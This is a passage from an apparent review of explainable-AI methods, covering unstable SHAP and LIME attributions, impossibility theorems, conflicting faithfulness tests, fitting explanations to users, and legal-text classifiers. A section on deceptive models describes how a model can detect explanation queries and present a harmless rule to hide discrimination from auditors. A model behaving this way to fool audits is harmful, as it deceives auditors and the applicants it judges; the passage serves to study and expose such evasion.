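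Explanations that change when a model is retrained are harder to judge. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained neural networks to classify electrocardiograms, using the same data but different random seeds. The models all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the signal should matter, it was 0.57. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn about hearts from the maps, but it doesn't prove that any map is wrong, because two networks can be equally accurate and work differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates the same effect by keeping SHAP fixed and comparing models that make the same predictions. It attributes the remaining disagreement between their explanations to the type of model.

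Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable importance rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and SHAP may rank either first depending on the random seed. They proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in such a case, because if one well-performing model relies more on income and another more on the ratio, any single ranking of the two must be wrong about one of the models.

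To make the rankings more stable, Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over many retrained models. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1 percent of rankings flipped, but the method reports ties between interchangeable inputs. Averaging is a good way to learn which inputs matter for the task. It is less suitable for explaining a bank's decision to a refused applicant, because only one of those models made the decision. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP computes the right values for each model, but an average over 25 models may not be true of the one the bank used.

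### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. More recent work confirms the disagreement, and Sarpong and Commey trace much of it to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference case, the meaning of an absent input and the size of the neighbourhood.

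*GRANITE* (2026) focuses on two causes of disagreement between methods, which are how they divide the effect of inputs that act together and how they treat correlated inputs. It splits the data into regions where interactions and correlations are weak, so that the methods agree within each region. For the risk score, one could separate applicants with irregular income from the rest. Within that group, high debt adds 60 points, and there is no joint effect to divide between debt and income.

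That repair works when the methods compute different but legitimate quantities. Other findings suggest that attributions may be wrong about effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by intervening on each feature and measuring the effect. In the linear version of the test, SHAP's importance scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the measured effects. For the direction of the effects, SHAP's correlation was −0.05, no better than chance, compared with 0.41 for the weights of a simple linear probe.

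### Deceptive models and maps that ignore the model

LIME and marginal SHAP query the black box about artificial cases, many of which look unlike real ones. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. A lender could decide real applications by gender, train a detector to recognise artificial cases, and switch to a harmless rule based on income whenever the detector flags one. The explanation would then show income as the reason, even though gender decided every real application. An auditor who receives only the explanations, or who runs standard software without examining the model, could miss the discrimination. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations, which should make this trick harder, though it has the problems described above.

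Saliency maps can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Raskutti and colleagues recount that Adebayo and colleagues found some saliency methods to be insensitive to the model or the labels they were supposed to explain. A map that only traces the outlines of a bird would look just as convincing for a network that had learned nothing about birds.

*Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* shows how to use brain scans to test whether explanations depend on what a model has learned. The researchers shuffled the labels of three datasets and trained networks until they memorised the random labels. Training accuracy reached 94.9, 76.0 and 84.0 percent, while accuracy on new scans stayed close to chance. They then compared each method's attributions for these networks with those for properly trained networks. If the two sets look alike, the attributions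 can't reflect what the properly trained network learned. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since an explanation can depend on the model and still misdescribe it.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, revised 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether people can infer a model's behavior from feature attributions. Their theorem concerns methods that are complete, meaning the contributions sum to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear, meaning the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, such methods can do no better than random guessing for inferring the model's behavior.

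An attribution can satisfy completeness without showing how a change in an input would affect the score. Suppose a black box scores people by income alone, and an applicant gets 40 points when the average is 70. Completeness requires the contributions to add up to the difference, so the contribution of income must be −30. The score might rise steadily with income, or it might dip just above the applicant's income before rising. A small increase in income would raise the score in the first case and lower it in the second, but the contribution is −30 in both.

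The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't guarantee that attributions won't mislead once a model may be complicated. Attributions can still be informative for simple models. For the bank's linear formula, the weights determine both the attributions and the effect of a raise. People often misreport the theorem. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both properties. The remedy is to define the question first and then test the model directly. To find out whether a small raise would help, the bank can enter a slightly higher income and run the model again.

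*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with simpler functions. It proves that attribution to single inputs can fail with just one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups instead. For the risk score, "Sixty points for debt together with irregular income, forty for the default" is an exact description, while any division of the 60 points between debt and irregular income hides the fact that neither counts alone.

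### Why tests of correctness conflict

In their review of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56 percent claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The word covers different tests, however. A deletion test removes the inputs an explanation names and measures how far the score falls. A sufficiency test keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score survives. Suppose an explanation may give the applicant with 100 risk points just one reason:

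| Test | Earlier default | High debt | Better reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: fall in score without it (higher is better) | 40 | 60 | High debt |
| Sufficiency: fall in score if only it remains (lower is better) | 60 | 100 | Earlier default |

Both tests are correct, because removing the debt would help more than removing the default, but only the default counts by itself.

A third measure, infidelity, checks whether attributions predict changes in the score. It subtracts many different amounts I from the input x and averages the squared error (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where φ is the attributions and s is the score. If the test removes one sign at a time, the narrow LIME result of 60, 60 and 40 has zero error, but SHAP's 30, 30 and 40 does not. If it removes all three at once, SHAP correctly predicts a fall of 100, while the narrow LIME result wrongly predicts 160. *Metamorphic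 Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a simpler check: whether changing the top-ranked input moves the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one. Exact SHAP values fail this check here because they rank the default first.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that deletion, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the others' rankings of explanations. They argue that this disagreement isn't measurement error. "High debt" on a list of reasons might mean that the decision depended on debt or that debt was enough to cause it, and someone has to choose a meaning before testing the explanation. That choice should depend on what the explanation is for. In the United States, for example, reasons for refusing credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the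 notice is also meant to help applicants see where they fell short. A procedure by researchers at Wells Fargo compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the groups of inputs with the largest Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to a particular test of faithfulness, and that its mathematical properties don't by themselves justify using it for notices.

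Deletion may also lower the score because the network was never trained on images with grey holes, whether or not the hidden region mattered. Retraining the model on such images avoids this problem, but it means testing a different model.

Planted ground truth is meant to provide the missing correct answers. A researcher builds a model whose workings are known, such as the risk score, or adds a marker to every training image of one class and checks whether the explanation finds it. Tests with a known formula work well for exposing gross errors. With a trained network, the researcher knows what is in the data but not what the network learned from it. If the researcher plants one feature and the network learns to use another, an explanation that names the second feature is correct but fails the test. Even with a known formula, researchers must agree on what the explanation should measure, since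 the correct values would be 0.5 and 0 for one version of SHAP and 0.25 each for the other.

### Whether agreement can replace correctness

Fresz and colleagues include consilience, or agreement between methods, on their list because most current methods don't guarantee correctness. Relying on agreement is reasonable where methods make different mistakes. If LIME and SHAP both identify debt as a factor, that result is less likely to come from random fluctuation in LIME's sampling. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, likewise treats agreement across TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME as the most informative kind.

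LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP are closely related. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP are both designed to compute Shapley values, so agreement between them mainly shows that the values were calculated correctly. LIME and Kernel SHAP both test the model on artificial cases, so a model built to produce misleading explanations with one may also do so with the other.

Methods can also agree and still leave the reader with a false belief. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose one sensor measures a patient's temperature plus the warmth of the room, and a second measures only the room. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give the room sensor importance. This is correct about the model, which uses that sensor,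 but a doctor may conclude that room temperature is a sign of illness. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of disease detection from poultry sounds, notes that constant background artefacts can produce high agreement between methods or models, and that similarity alone doesn't show whether the agreement exceeds chance.

Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one of them is wrong either. In the example with A and B, LIME would correctly give A about 1, because switching A off lowers the output by 1, and marginal SHAP would correctly give it 0.5, the distance from the average. So agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, and disagreement is mostly a reason to find out what each method computed. An organisation that wants to know whether its model uses B would learn more from changing B and rerunning the model than from adding a third attribution method.

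### Explanations that complement each other

Several explanations can also be useful because each supplies what the others leave out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) starts from the conclusions people wrongly draw from a single explanation. In its example, cholesterol is the largest factor in an attribution for a patient's risk of a heart attack, and the patient assumes that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual shows that lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction. By itself, the counterfactual might suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, which the attribution corrects.

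The second explanation should tell people something the first didn't, but share enough context with it for people to connect the two. It may be more or less detailed than the first. By this standard, decision rules and counterfactuals are a poor pair because they overlap too much, and so are a counterfactual and a global ranking of inputs, because they have too little in common.

The first bank's applicant would benefit from such a pair. The counterfactual, closing the loan and earning €10,000 more, would show that the open loan mattered even though the attribution gave it a zero. Xuan and colleagues haven't yet tested their pairs with users, and two explanations take longer to read than one. Pairing explanations also doesn't make either one correct, and a true counterfactual may only make a wrong attribution more convincing.

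### How sure an explanation is

A model's confidence in its prediction doesn't measure how reliable the explanation is. A model may be 95 percent sure that a customer will default, while the explanation of that prediction is little better than a guess. People who see only the model's confidence may assume it applies to the explanation too.

Software can estimate some of the uncertainty in an explanation. Running LIME or Kernel SHAP repeatedly on one model shows how much its results vary with sampling. The error of LIME's linear fit shows how well a straight line describes the model near the case, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested presenting it to users. To estimate variation from retraining, Caraker and colleagues train at least five models and divide the average difference between two inputs' importance by its standard error. They treat the order of the two inputs as unstable if the result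 is below 1.96. AGRI-Fidelity also mentions conformal prediction, which can bound how much explanations vary without assuming a particular distribution.

None of these estimates shows whether an explanation answers the right question. Conditional SHAP gives B exactly 0.25 on every run, so its interval would have no width, even though the model never uses B. Raskutti and colleagues describe this as stable but consistently answering the wrong question. A useful statement of confidence would therefore name the comparison as well as the margin of error, for instance "income lowered the score by 8 to 12 points compared with the average applicant".

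### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and its reader can't tell where. Rudin also disputes that people must give up accuracy for interpretability, particularly for data in tables with meaningful columns. Lundberg and Lee partly agree, calling a simple model its own best explanation, but they hold that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets.

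Rudin's argument is strongest against surrogates and attributions that stand in for the whole model. It is weaker against limited statements such as the counterfactual about an income of €60,000, which is sound even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. A black box can therefore come with some explanations that are certainly correct, but not with a complete account that an applicant or auditor could check by hand, as they can with a sum of points.

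An interpretable model doesn't solve the problem of correlated inputs either. If inputs A and B are correlated, a sparse linear model may put all its weight on A, then put it all on B when retrained. Each formula describes its own model exactly, but either could mislead someone who wants to know what matters in the world. Still, readers can see which input the model uses without having to choose between versions of SHAP.

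The more practical objection is that an interpretable model may not exist for the task. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but say that no such design is known for many modern systems, including large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to fill this gap by making correctness a goal of training. It sets two conditions: agreement, which requires that relevance scores predict the effects of actual interventions within a set tolerance, and validity, which excludes methods that remove inputs in ways the model would never encounter. Even with such a model, someone has to decide which interventions matter and how large an error is acceptable. A bank's table of three or twelve criteria requires neither decision, and the bank should have to show what a black box adds.

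## Fit with the person, the task and the moment

Situatedness is how well an explanation fits the person using it, their task, the moment and the setting. A bank that publishes its whole scoring formula still has to decide what to write to an applicant it refuses and what to show the loan officer, because the formula is correct for both but they need different things from it.

Fit overlaps with personalisation, simplicity and interactivity, three narrower qualities already in the published lists. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) separates interactivity from adaptability, which means that a system automatically changes its behaviour to suit the user and the task.

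An explanation can have any of these qualities and still not fit. A two-line summary is simple, but an auditor can do little with it. A chatbot is interactive, but a loan officer with ten minutes and a customer at the desk may have no time to question it. An explanation can also lack some of these qualities and still fit. Suppose the officer's screen always showed the note "Years employed counts only the current job." The note would be the same for every officer and couldn't answer questions, but it would help an officer notice when the form had left out an applicant's ten years of earlier work.

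Some researchers use the term differently. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), "situated explainability" means using augmented reality to place explanations in the user's surroundings. People found this more engaging than conventional tools, but it took more mental effort. An explanation displayed on the right object may still not suit the user's task.

### From photocopiers to AI

The idea comes from anthropology. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) describes a study at Xerox's research centre of people using a large copier with a computerised "expert help system". Its designers had assumed that people act by following plans. Suchman contrasts two navigators. A European navigator charts a course, corrects the ship whenever it strays, and can explain the route by producing the plan. A navigator from Truk in the Pacific sets off towards an objective, steers by the wind,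 the waves and the stars, and can point to the destination but can't describe the course. Suchman argues that people always act like the Trukese navigator, because plans are too vague to settle what to do in each new circumstance.

Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* gives an example in which the instructions on a jammed copier are to reload all the pages in their original order, but the user knows that only the last page needs copying again. The instructions follow the procedure correctly but don't fit the situation.

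Engineers already hoped that computers might "explain themselves" when Suchman studied the copier, and she traced its failures to its insensitivity to particular circumstances. An explanation method that receives a model and a case, but no information about who is reading or why, is insensitive in the same way. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020) was an early attempt to apply this thinking to AI. It examines automated moderation of online communities, where the setting of an explanation extends beyond one person's exchange with the system.

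Designers often don't know in advance the situation they are designing for. Müller-Birn, Tebbe and colleagues (2021) describe three of their projects in *Situated Case Studies for a Human-Centered Design of Explanation User Interfaces*. In the first, they wanted to help patients decide whether to donate medical data under differential privacy, a technique that limits what anyone can learn about a single person. They thought they knew their audience, then realised that clinical researchers also needed explanations and that their own team of specialists had open questions about the technique.

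In the second project, a media researcher studied YouTube comments that software had grouped by meaning. The researcher accepted the picture of the groups without question, so the designers had to find a need for explanation that the user hadn't noticed. The third project concerned meetings about what is best for a patient. A doctor would normally present a personal interpretation of the model's output, but a medical ethicist wanted the participants to be able to dispute the output themselves. The three projects are evidence of how hard it is to identify the situation, but they were all unfinished, so they can't show whether the resulting explanations worked.

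Dhar and colleagues turn the idea into a design process that asks who needs the explanation, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it. They apply it to an imagined hospital model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will return within 30 days. A clinician who receives a high-risk alert has little time and needs an explanation that supports an intervention. The hospital has little money for explanation software. Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP and suggest a ranked bar chart. They then ask whom this design leaves out, and note that the patient gets no explanation and that a senior cardiologist may need something different from an overworked junior doctor.

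A designer can ask all three questions and still choose a poor fit, as the choice of SHAP in this example shows. The scheme by Dhar and colleagues itself assigns counterfactuals, not SHAP, to professionals such as clinicians. If the longest SHAP bar is for earlier hospital stays, the clinician learns why the risk is high but can't change that history.

### How priorities change with the task

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 specialists in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, to rate the importance of twelve criteria for explanations from 1 to 5. Each specialist considered one application, such as loan approval or medical diagnosis, and up to six tasks: improving the model, finding out what the AI can do, making decisions with its help, adjusting it, learning about the subject, and auditing. In a second survey,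 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets rated the same criteria for an AI investment adviser, after a training exercise on what each criterion meant. This survey left out the task of improving the model.

In this selection of the average ratings, the specialists' figure comes first and the crowd workers' second.

| Criterion | Deciding with the AI's help | Finding out what the AI can do | Auditing |
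|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.14 / 4.31 | 4.09 / 4.12 | 4.54 / 4.78 |
| Completeness | 3.11 / 3.59 | 3.23 / 3.69 | 4.37 / 4.19 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.97 / 4.19 | 4.20 / 4.28 | 3.49 / 3.72 |
| Actionability | 3.91 / 4.03 | 3.69 / 3.88 | 3.06 / 3.66 |
| Interactivity | 4.29 / 3.81 | 3.80 / 3.75 | 3.89 / 3.97 |

The importance of completeness varied most with the task, as the specialists ranked it last of the twelve criteria for making a decision but third for an audit. Correctness came first overall in both groups. Admitting the explanation's limits and showing how uncertain the AI is also scored highly throughout, though few methods do either. The time available mattered too. One specialist thought it acceptable for an explanation used to adjust a system to be harder to understand, because the user "has time to stop and think for a while".

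The two groups disagreed about who should find the right explanation. For decisions, the specialists rated interactivity above everything else, while the crowd workers ranked it seventh. For finding out what the AI can do, the crowd workers ranked personalisation joint first, while the specialists ranked it ninth. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may want the system to offer a suitable explanation without being asked.

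These are opinions about imagined tasks, and people may not know what would help them, as the media researcher's case shows. The specialists' priorities didn't differ significantly between applications, but only about seven people rated each one, so this is weak evidence that lending and medicine call for the same explanations.

### One attribution for three readers

The attribution for the refused applicant was −10 for income, −20 for years employed and 0 for the open loan, compared with the average applicant. The loan officer knows what average customers look like, so this attribution suits them fairly well if they see it before deciding.

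This explanation suits the applicant badly because its numbers add up to −30, the distance from the average, while the applicant needs only 20 more points. A better comparison would be someone who just qualifies, for example with €50,000, four years of employment and one loan. The contributions would then be −10, −10 and 0, which add up to the 20-point shortfall. Simpler wording wouldn't have fixed the original explanation, because the applicant needs a different calculation.

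An auditor who wants to know whether the bank treats people alike can learn almost nothing from one attribution. The auditor needs attributions for many applicants, all calculated against the same comparison group. If the bank compared young applicants with other young applicants and everyone else with the general average, each explanation might suit its reader, but the auditor couldn't compare the explanations.

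### A blood test that hasn't come back

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine an urgent-care clinic that uses a score to decide which patients with chest pain see a cardiologist the same day:

score = 1 × abnormal ECG + 1 × elevated troponin + 0.5 × age over 65 − 1 × clear non-cardiac cause

Each item is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores 2 or more. A patient over 65 has an abnormal ECG, but the result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is still pending. The nurse enters 0 for troponin, so the patient scores 1.5 and has to wait. When the result comes back elevated, the score rises to 2.5.

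While the troponin test is pending, an explanation can correctly list the points as 1 for the ECG, 0.5 for age and 0 for troponin. But the nurse needs to know whether the 0 means a normal result or no result yet. "Troponin pending, fast-track if elevated" is a much better explanation at that moment.

People reviewing the score without time pressure need a different explanation. A table of all sixteen combinations shows that the clinic fast-tracks a patient only if the ECG is abnormal, the troponin is elevated and there is no clear non-cardiac cause. Age never changes the decision, although it adds half a point every time. The people who maintain the score should know this, since they presumably included age for a reason. The nurse can't use that table while a patient with chest pain is waiting. Liao and colleagues cite research by Xie and colleagues in which decision-makers under time pressure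 wanted fewer distractions and were less interested in how the whole model worked.

### A chart for someone who can't see it

Most explanation software produces charts or heat maps. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations with users. Three mentioned accessibility, mainly for colour-blind people, and only one included participants who reported any visual impairment.

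The researchers then built a traffic-prediction tool that worked with screen readers and offered simplified and detailed versions of both LIME and SHAP. Six accessibility experts examined it first and mainly recommended adding descriptive text. Three people with sight loss then tried it, two of them completely blind. All three thought the simplified versions gave a better overall understanding, though participants preferred detailed LIME when they needed depth. They found tables hard to follow even when the screen reader read out the row headers, and preferred short paragraphs or simple points. These findings justify more research, but three participants are too few to base design rules on.

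The added text also shows how easily a description can leave out key information. A listener learns from the caption for the simplified SHAP chart that a higher value means more influence, but not which input has the higher value. The caption for detailed LIME includes the values, 1,778.71 for road occupancy and 1,336.19 for speed. For the loan attribution, one sentence could replace the chart: "Compared with the average applicant, you lost ten points for income and twenty for years employed."

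### What happens when the reader asks a question

Most methods don't take these differences as input. SHAP uses a model, a case and background data, and with the same settings it returns the same numbers for a nurse, a patient and an auditor. Someone can choose another comparison group or ask for fewer reasons, but they must already know what the reader needs.

The fit therefore depends largely on the interface around the method. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, report that static explanations are still the most common. Interactive interfaces most often let people ask for clarification or simulate a change in the input. Conversational systems go further. TalkToModel, for example, translates a typed question into an operation on the model, such as computing an attribution. In newer designs, a language model interprets the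 question and writes the reply, while ordinary explanation software calculates the numbers. This reduces the risk that the language model will invent them.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether such systems correct people's misunderstandings. Xuan and Sokol had proposed pairing complementary explanations in 2025, but the new study shows that a second explanation may not be enough. The researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about "Alex", a fictional applicant for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

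The participants generally understood what was on the screen, then drew conclusions it didn't support. Four assumed that a negative contribution showed which way Alex should change that input. Seven thought the inputs in the counterfactual must be the most important. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves. When they saw all three explanations side by side, some took apparent agreement as proof they had been right, and others ignored whatever didn't fit. A conversational system that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because its answers didn't show people why their first inference was wrong.

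Xuan and colleagues therefore added a step. If someone looking at a curve asks which input matters most, the system first explains why the curve can't show this, then provides an attribution that does. They tested this online with 316 people. Some saw only an explanation, some could also use a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and some had the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

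| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Limits and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The chatbot seems to have done more than teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often, because they also did better on the four questions that had an answer. With attributions, for example, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 percent. People still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions, however. The online study had no group whose chatbot supplied a second explanation without mentioning limits, so the evidence that a second explanation alone isn't enough comes from the nine interviews.

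By an automated count of the chat logs, 77.5 percent of the questions people typed went beyond the explanation they were shown. When people were shown attributions, the most common of these questions was how the applicant could get a better score.

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) describe explanations that are faithful but "conversationally inert": they don't adapt to the user or invite a follow-up. In one of their scenarios, a health app advises Margaret, who is 72, to raise something with her doctor. She asks, "What did I say that worried you?" The app replies that she reported fatigue on five of the last seven days, that her blood pressure averaged 142/91 and that her medication adherence was 61 percent. She reads this twice, puts the phone down and never mentions it to her doctor. The reply is accurate, but Margaret asked what she had said, so the app could have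 started with her fatigue and let her ask about the rest. In another scenario, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation three times without finding out which step she has misunderstood.

Mathur and Desai offer these as provocations, not experiments, and they recognise the opposite danger. In their third scenario, a travel assistant says it chose a destination because the user has a child and likes the outdoors. The explanation fits the conversation well, but the user can't tell whether those facts influenced the choice. Language models' explanations of their own answers have the same problem.

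Pafla and colleagues propose a stricter requirement: people should be able to change one fact and see a definite effect. In their clinic example, a doctor asks a chat assistant what would happen if only the troponin result changed to normal. The assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture. It has responded to the follow-up, but the doctor still has nothing to check. A system that reran the score with the new value would meet the requirement. The exchange is invented, so it doesn't show how often real assistants answer this vaguely.

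### Whether anyone can measure fit

Situatedness can seem too vague to be a criterion. If everything depends on the person and the moment, a designer can blame any bad result on the context, and nobody can say which of two methods is better. Müller-Birn and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that a situated approach doesn't try "to establish one correct understanding and set of metrics".

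But researchers can fix the context and then compare. Xuan and colleagues did this by giving similar readers the same credit scenario and questions, and varying only the help they received. To compare methods across tasks, Liao and colleagues suggest scoring each method on every criterion and weighting the scores by their importance for the task. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for ease of understanding, and method B scores the reverse. With the specialists' ratings as weights, A scores higher for auditing, by 0.68 to 0.62, and B scores higher for decisions by the same margin. The methods can therefore be compared for a given task, but neither is best for both.

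However, the weighting seriously undervalues correctness. With all twelve criteria, correctness carries only about 9 percent of the weight for decisions, so a completely false explanation with full marks on everything else would score about 91 percent. It would be safer to require a minimum level of correctness first and use the weights only to choose among the methods that reach it.

Pafla and colleagues raise a more radical objection: nobody can fix the context in advance. They argue that what is relevant emerges as people act, so a longer description of the situation won't capture it. That is a good reason to observe people at work before designing a test, and to test again when the work changes. Measurement is still possible, because their own requirement is easy to test. Researchers could ask the clinic's staff to predict how changing a troponin result would affect the system's output,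 then enter the new value and count how often the staff were right.

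## Agreement with experts' reasons

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a knowledgeable person would count as a reason. As the newsgroup classifier showed, plausibility and correctness do not always go together. Suppose another classifier is given the facts of a human rights case in which the applicant had waited nine years for a judgment in Moscow, and it predicts that the court found the trial unfair.

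| | The explanation names the nine-year wait | The explanation names the word "Moscow" |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on the wait | Correct and plausible | Incorrect and implausible |
| The model relied on "Moscow" | Incorrect but plausible | Correct but implausible |

A lawyer who reads the explanation can tell which column of the table applies, but not which row. If the model relied on "Moscow", an explanation that reveals this is the most valuable one in the table, because it shows that the model has learned where violations were common instead of what makes a trial unfair, and a developer can act on that. If the explanation named the nine-year wait instead, it would satisfy the lawyer and hide the fault.

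Law is a good field for testing plausibility because lawyers have to give reasons for their conclusions and courts publish theirs, so researchers can compare a model's explanations with those reasons.

### Experts' reasons as the right answer

Some researchers use this comparison to score explanation methods. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) measures how well several methods pick out the passages that human annotators marked as important in 101 Indian court cases. It calls these annotations the "ground truth", but they show only what the annotators found important. If the model relied on something else, a correct explanation would get a low score.

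In other studies, lawyers rate explanations written by language models. These ratings measure only the explanations' plausibility. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts gave GPT-4 an average of 3.91 out of 4 for how well its explanations fitted the statutes it had predicted. In *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates rated 100 explanations of predicted appeal judgments for clarity, usefulness and how well each linked its points together.

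Good legal prose can mislead even experts about the law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on a Polish exam for members of the National Board of Appeal. The models' judgments at first looked legally valid even to the examiners, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. Explanations can also sway AI judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the explanations. The judges' verdicts shifted with the explanations, by amounts that differed between judges and datasets.

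### Heat maps for legal text

In *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*, Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020) adapted Grad-CAM from images to sentences. Their program turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and lines the vectors up in word order. A convolutional network then slides small filters along them, much as it would across the pixels of an image, averages the results and chooses a class. Grad-CAM works back from the score of that class and gives each word, or part of a word, a heat value for its influence on that score.

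One dataset came from 50 decisions by the US Board of Veterans' Appeals about post-traumatic stress disorder. The network had to sort sentences by role, such as evidence, reasoning or legal rule. In one sentence that it correctly classified as evidence, the heat map highlighted "medical records" most strongly, which a lawyer would probably accept as a reason.

To compare networks, Górski and colleagues measured the share of words whose heat exceeds a fraction t of the hottest word's. If four words have heat values of 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 and t is 0.15, the share is 0.5. At the same t, the average share was 0.48 for a network that used word vectors from the language model BERT and 0.67 for one that used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 84 and 85 percent. A lawyer might therefore find the BERT network's heat maps more focused and convincing, although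 it was no better at the task.

Unlike the 2020 paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective* had lawyers evaluate the explanations. Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) asked legal professionals to judge how accurately Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP explained a legal text classifier. They also asked participants what qualities an AI system for legal decisions should have and what they understood by "explainable AI", treating these questions as a pilot for a larger study. The accuracy judgments, like the ratings of written explanations, are better evidence of plausibility than of correctness.

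### Ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) measured both properties on the same explanations. They first built a new dataset, because earlier ones contained serious errors. In one, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never decided whether a violation occurred. The researchers then trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, to distinguish 1,573 cases with a violation from 1,573 without. It reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

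They then used two methods to extract the passages behind each prediction:

- **MaRC** gives every word a value λ between 0 and 1 and replaces the word with the mixture λ · word + (1 − λ) · blank. It adjusts these values until the words it keeps preserve the prediction, the words it drops no longer support it, and the kept words are few and close together.
- **ISR** collects candidate passages with seven scoring methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and random scoring. For each case it keeps the candidates whose removal changes the prediction most.

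Two formulas measured how faithful the passages were to the model. In both, p(x) is the model's confidence in its prediction when it reads the whole case, p(R) when it reads only the extracted passages, p(x∖R) when it reads everything except those passages, and p(0) when it reads a blank text.

Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

normalised sufficiency = [Suff(R) − Suff(0)] / [1 − Suff(0)]

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R)) / [1 − Suff(0)]

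Suppose the model is 90 percent confident with the whole case, 50 percent with a blank one, 80 percent with the passages alone, and 70 percent with the passages removed. Suff(R) is then 0.9 and Suff(0) is 0.6, so normalised sufficiency is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The passages alone preserve three quarters of the confidence that the text adds, and removing them eliminates half of it.

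| | Random | LIME | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| F1 with only the passages (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| F1 without the passages (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

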